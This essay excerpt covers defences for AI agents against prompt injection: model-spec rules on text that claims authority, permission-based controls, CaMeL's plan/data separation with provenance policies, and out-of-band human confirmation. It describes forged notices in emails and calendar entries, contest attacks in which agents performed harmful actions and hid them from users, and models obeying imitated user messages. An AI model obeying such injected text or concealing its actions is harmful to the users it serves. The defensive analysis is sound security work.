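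Anthropic applies a lower standard to supposed operator text in the user's turn when it asks Claude to be more careful. In its example, the system prompt allows swearing and the supposed operator text asks Claude not to swear. Claude can comply, because it would avoid swearing at a user's request anyway. Unlike the comparison of downsides, this argument does not depend on who sent the message, because everyone who could have written it has the authority to make that request. The sender does matter when the text claims that the operator now permits something the system prompt forbids, because only the operator can give that permission.

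Under the constitution, if another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should also treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, especially before an action it cannot undo, and should never assume that a channel is fully secure. A valid notice that the finance director has approved a payment would therefore give the office agent a reason to look up the approval in the finance system.

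OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) gives tool outputs, quoted text and attached files no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions in them as information. A user or developer can delegate authority to such text, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in an attached document. Under this rule, the forged line in the office email has no authority even if it contains the correct session identifier. Even a genuine system message cannot override the Model Spec's root-level rules, which have the highest authority.

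Under both documents, text from an email or web page does not become an order just because it is presented as one. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but do not guarantee that the models will. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, several models from both companies and from Google obeyed imitations of user messages almost as often as real ones.

### Why message text should not authorise risky actions

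On a more radical view, no text in the model's input should be able to authorise a dangerous action, whatever its marker. The argument applies even to strong markers, because OpenClaw's faults put outside text under the real label, a compromised sender can sign a harmful order with its own key, and a model can correctly identify an email and still obey it. If ordinary code decides which actions are possible, these failures can still change what the model tries to do but cannot extend its permissions.

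This protection is needed even when attacks rarely succeed. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attacks in 41 agent scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a forger can revise an email after each failure. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt.

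Permissions are the simplest control. If the office agent can read mail and send messages within the company but has no tool for payments, it still cannot make a payment after receiving a notice that payments no longer need approval, whether the notice is genuine or forged. OpenClaw recommends deciding first who may contact the agent, then where it may act, and relying on the model last. But permissions set in advance are coarse. An agent that may send any file to any colleague can still send a file to a colleague who should not have it.

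The user's request is also text, but it has to be able to make the agent act, for example by sending an email. The software records who has logged in and can grant the session permissions based on that person's account. The request then selects an action from those the program already allows. Nothing written in the request, such as a claim to be an administrator, can add to those actions.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

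CaMeL applies this principle to the flow of information through a task. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the employee asks the office agent to send the minutes to the person who chaired this morning's meeting, whose address is in the calendar. CaMeL handles the task in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a short program for the task. It does not read the calendar or the minutes.
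2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools named in it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the calendar entry and extracts the chair's address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the employee.

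If the calendar entry contains a forged notice with a request for the payroll file, CaMeL prevents the notice from adding a step to the program, even if the forgery goes undetected, because the privileged model never receives it. But an attacker who can edit the calendar could still replace the chair's address, and the planned step would then send the minutes to a stranger.

The records are meant to stop this second attack. When the program computes a new value from a and b, the interpreter calculates

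sources(new value) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(new value) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The new value keeps the sources of all its inputs, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. In the example, the policy could require that an email's recipient be allowed to read its attachment. If only the people at the meeting may read the minutes, the interpreter blocks the email to the stranger's address, even if the calendar entry looks official.

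Data can affect whether an action happens without supplying any of the values the action uses. For example, a program might send the minutes of a meeting only if the calendar entry shows that the meeting took place. The agent's decision to send them then depends on the calendar, even though the minutes come from elsewhere. CaMeL's strict mode counts the sources of the condition as sources of everything that happens inside the branch. This catches more attacks but also blocks many legitimate actions, which helps explain why, in the test with forged data, strict mode had a 0% attack rate but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

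The drop in performance was smaller in the original evaluation. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone has to write the policies, and a policy that requires confirmation too often may lead employees to approve everything.

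Some useful tasks do not fit the method well. For example, if the employee asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the privileged model cannot plan the steps until the email has been read. CaMeL also does not check whether the data is true. A false sentence in the minutes can still appear in a summary, and a wrong date can lead to a meeting on the wrong day if the policy allows it.

OpenClaw recommends a looser arrangement, in which a reader agent without dangerous tools summarises outside content for the main agent. The summary is free text, so it can carry an attacker's instruction to the main agent, which does have those tools. CaMeL avoids this by keeping the extracted data away from the model that plans the task. Both still rely on software that handles trust correctly. The normal version of CaMeL once lost track of where some data came from, much as OpenClaw lost its "trusted: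 false" setting.

### Confirmation through another channel

A person can decide cases that fixed rules cannot. Before a risky action, the office agent's software could ask the employee for approval through a phone app, where neither the email nor the model can supply the answer. The software must build the question from the tool call itself, because if the model writes it, an injected instruction can make a payment to a stranger look like a routine invoice. The software should also tie the approval to the exact recipient, amount and file, so that the agent cannot change them afterwards.

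OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands cover the exact request and, where possible, the local files that the command names directly. Its maintainers acknowledge that the approvals do not cover everything a program may load while it runs. An employee could therefore approve a familiar script without knowing that an attacker has changed another file the script uses. For stronger protection, the maintainers recommend a sandbox and a separate host, which limit the damage from a mistaken approval.
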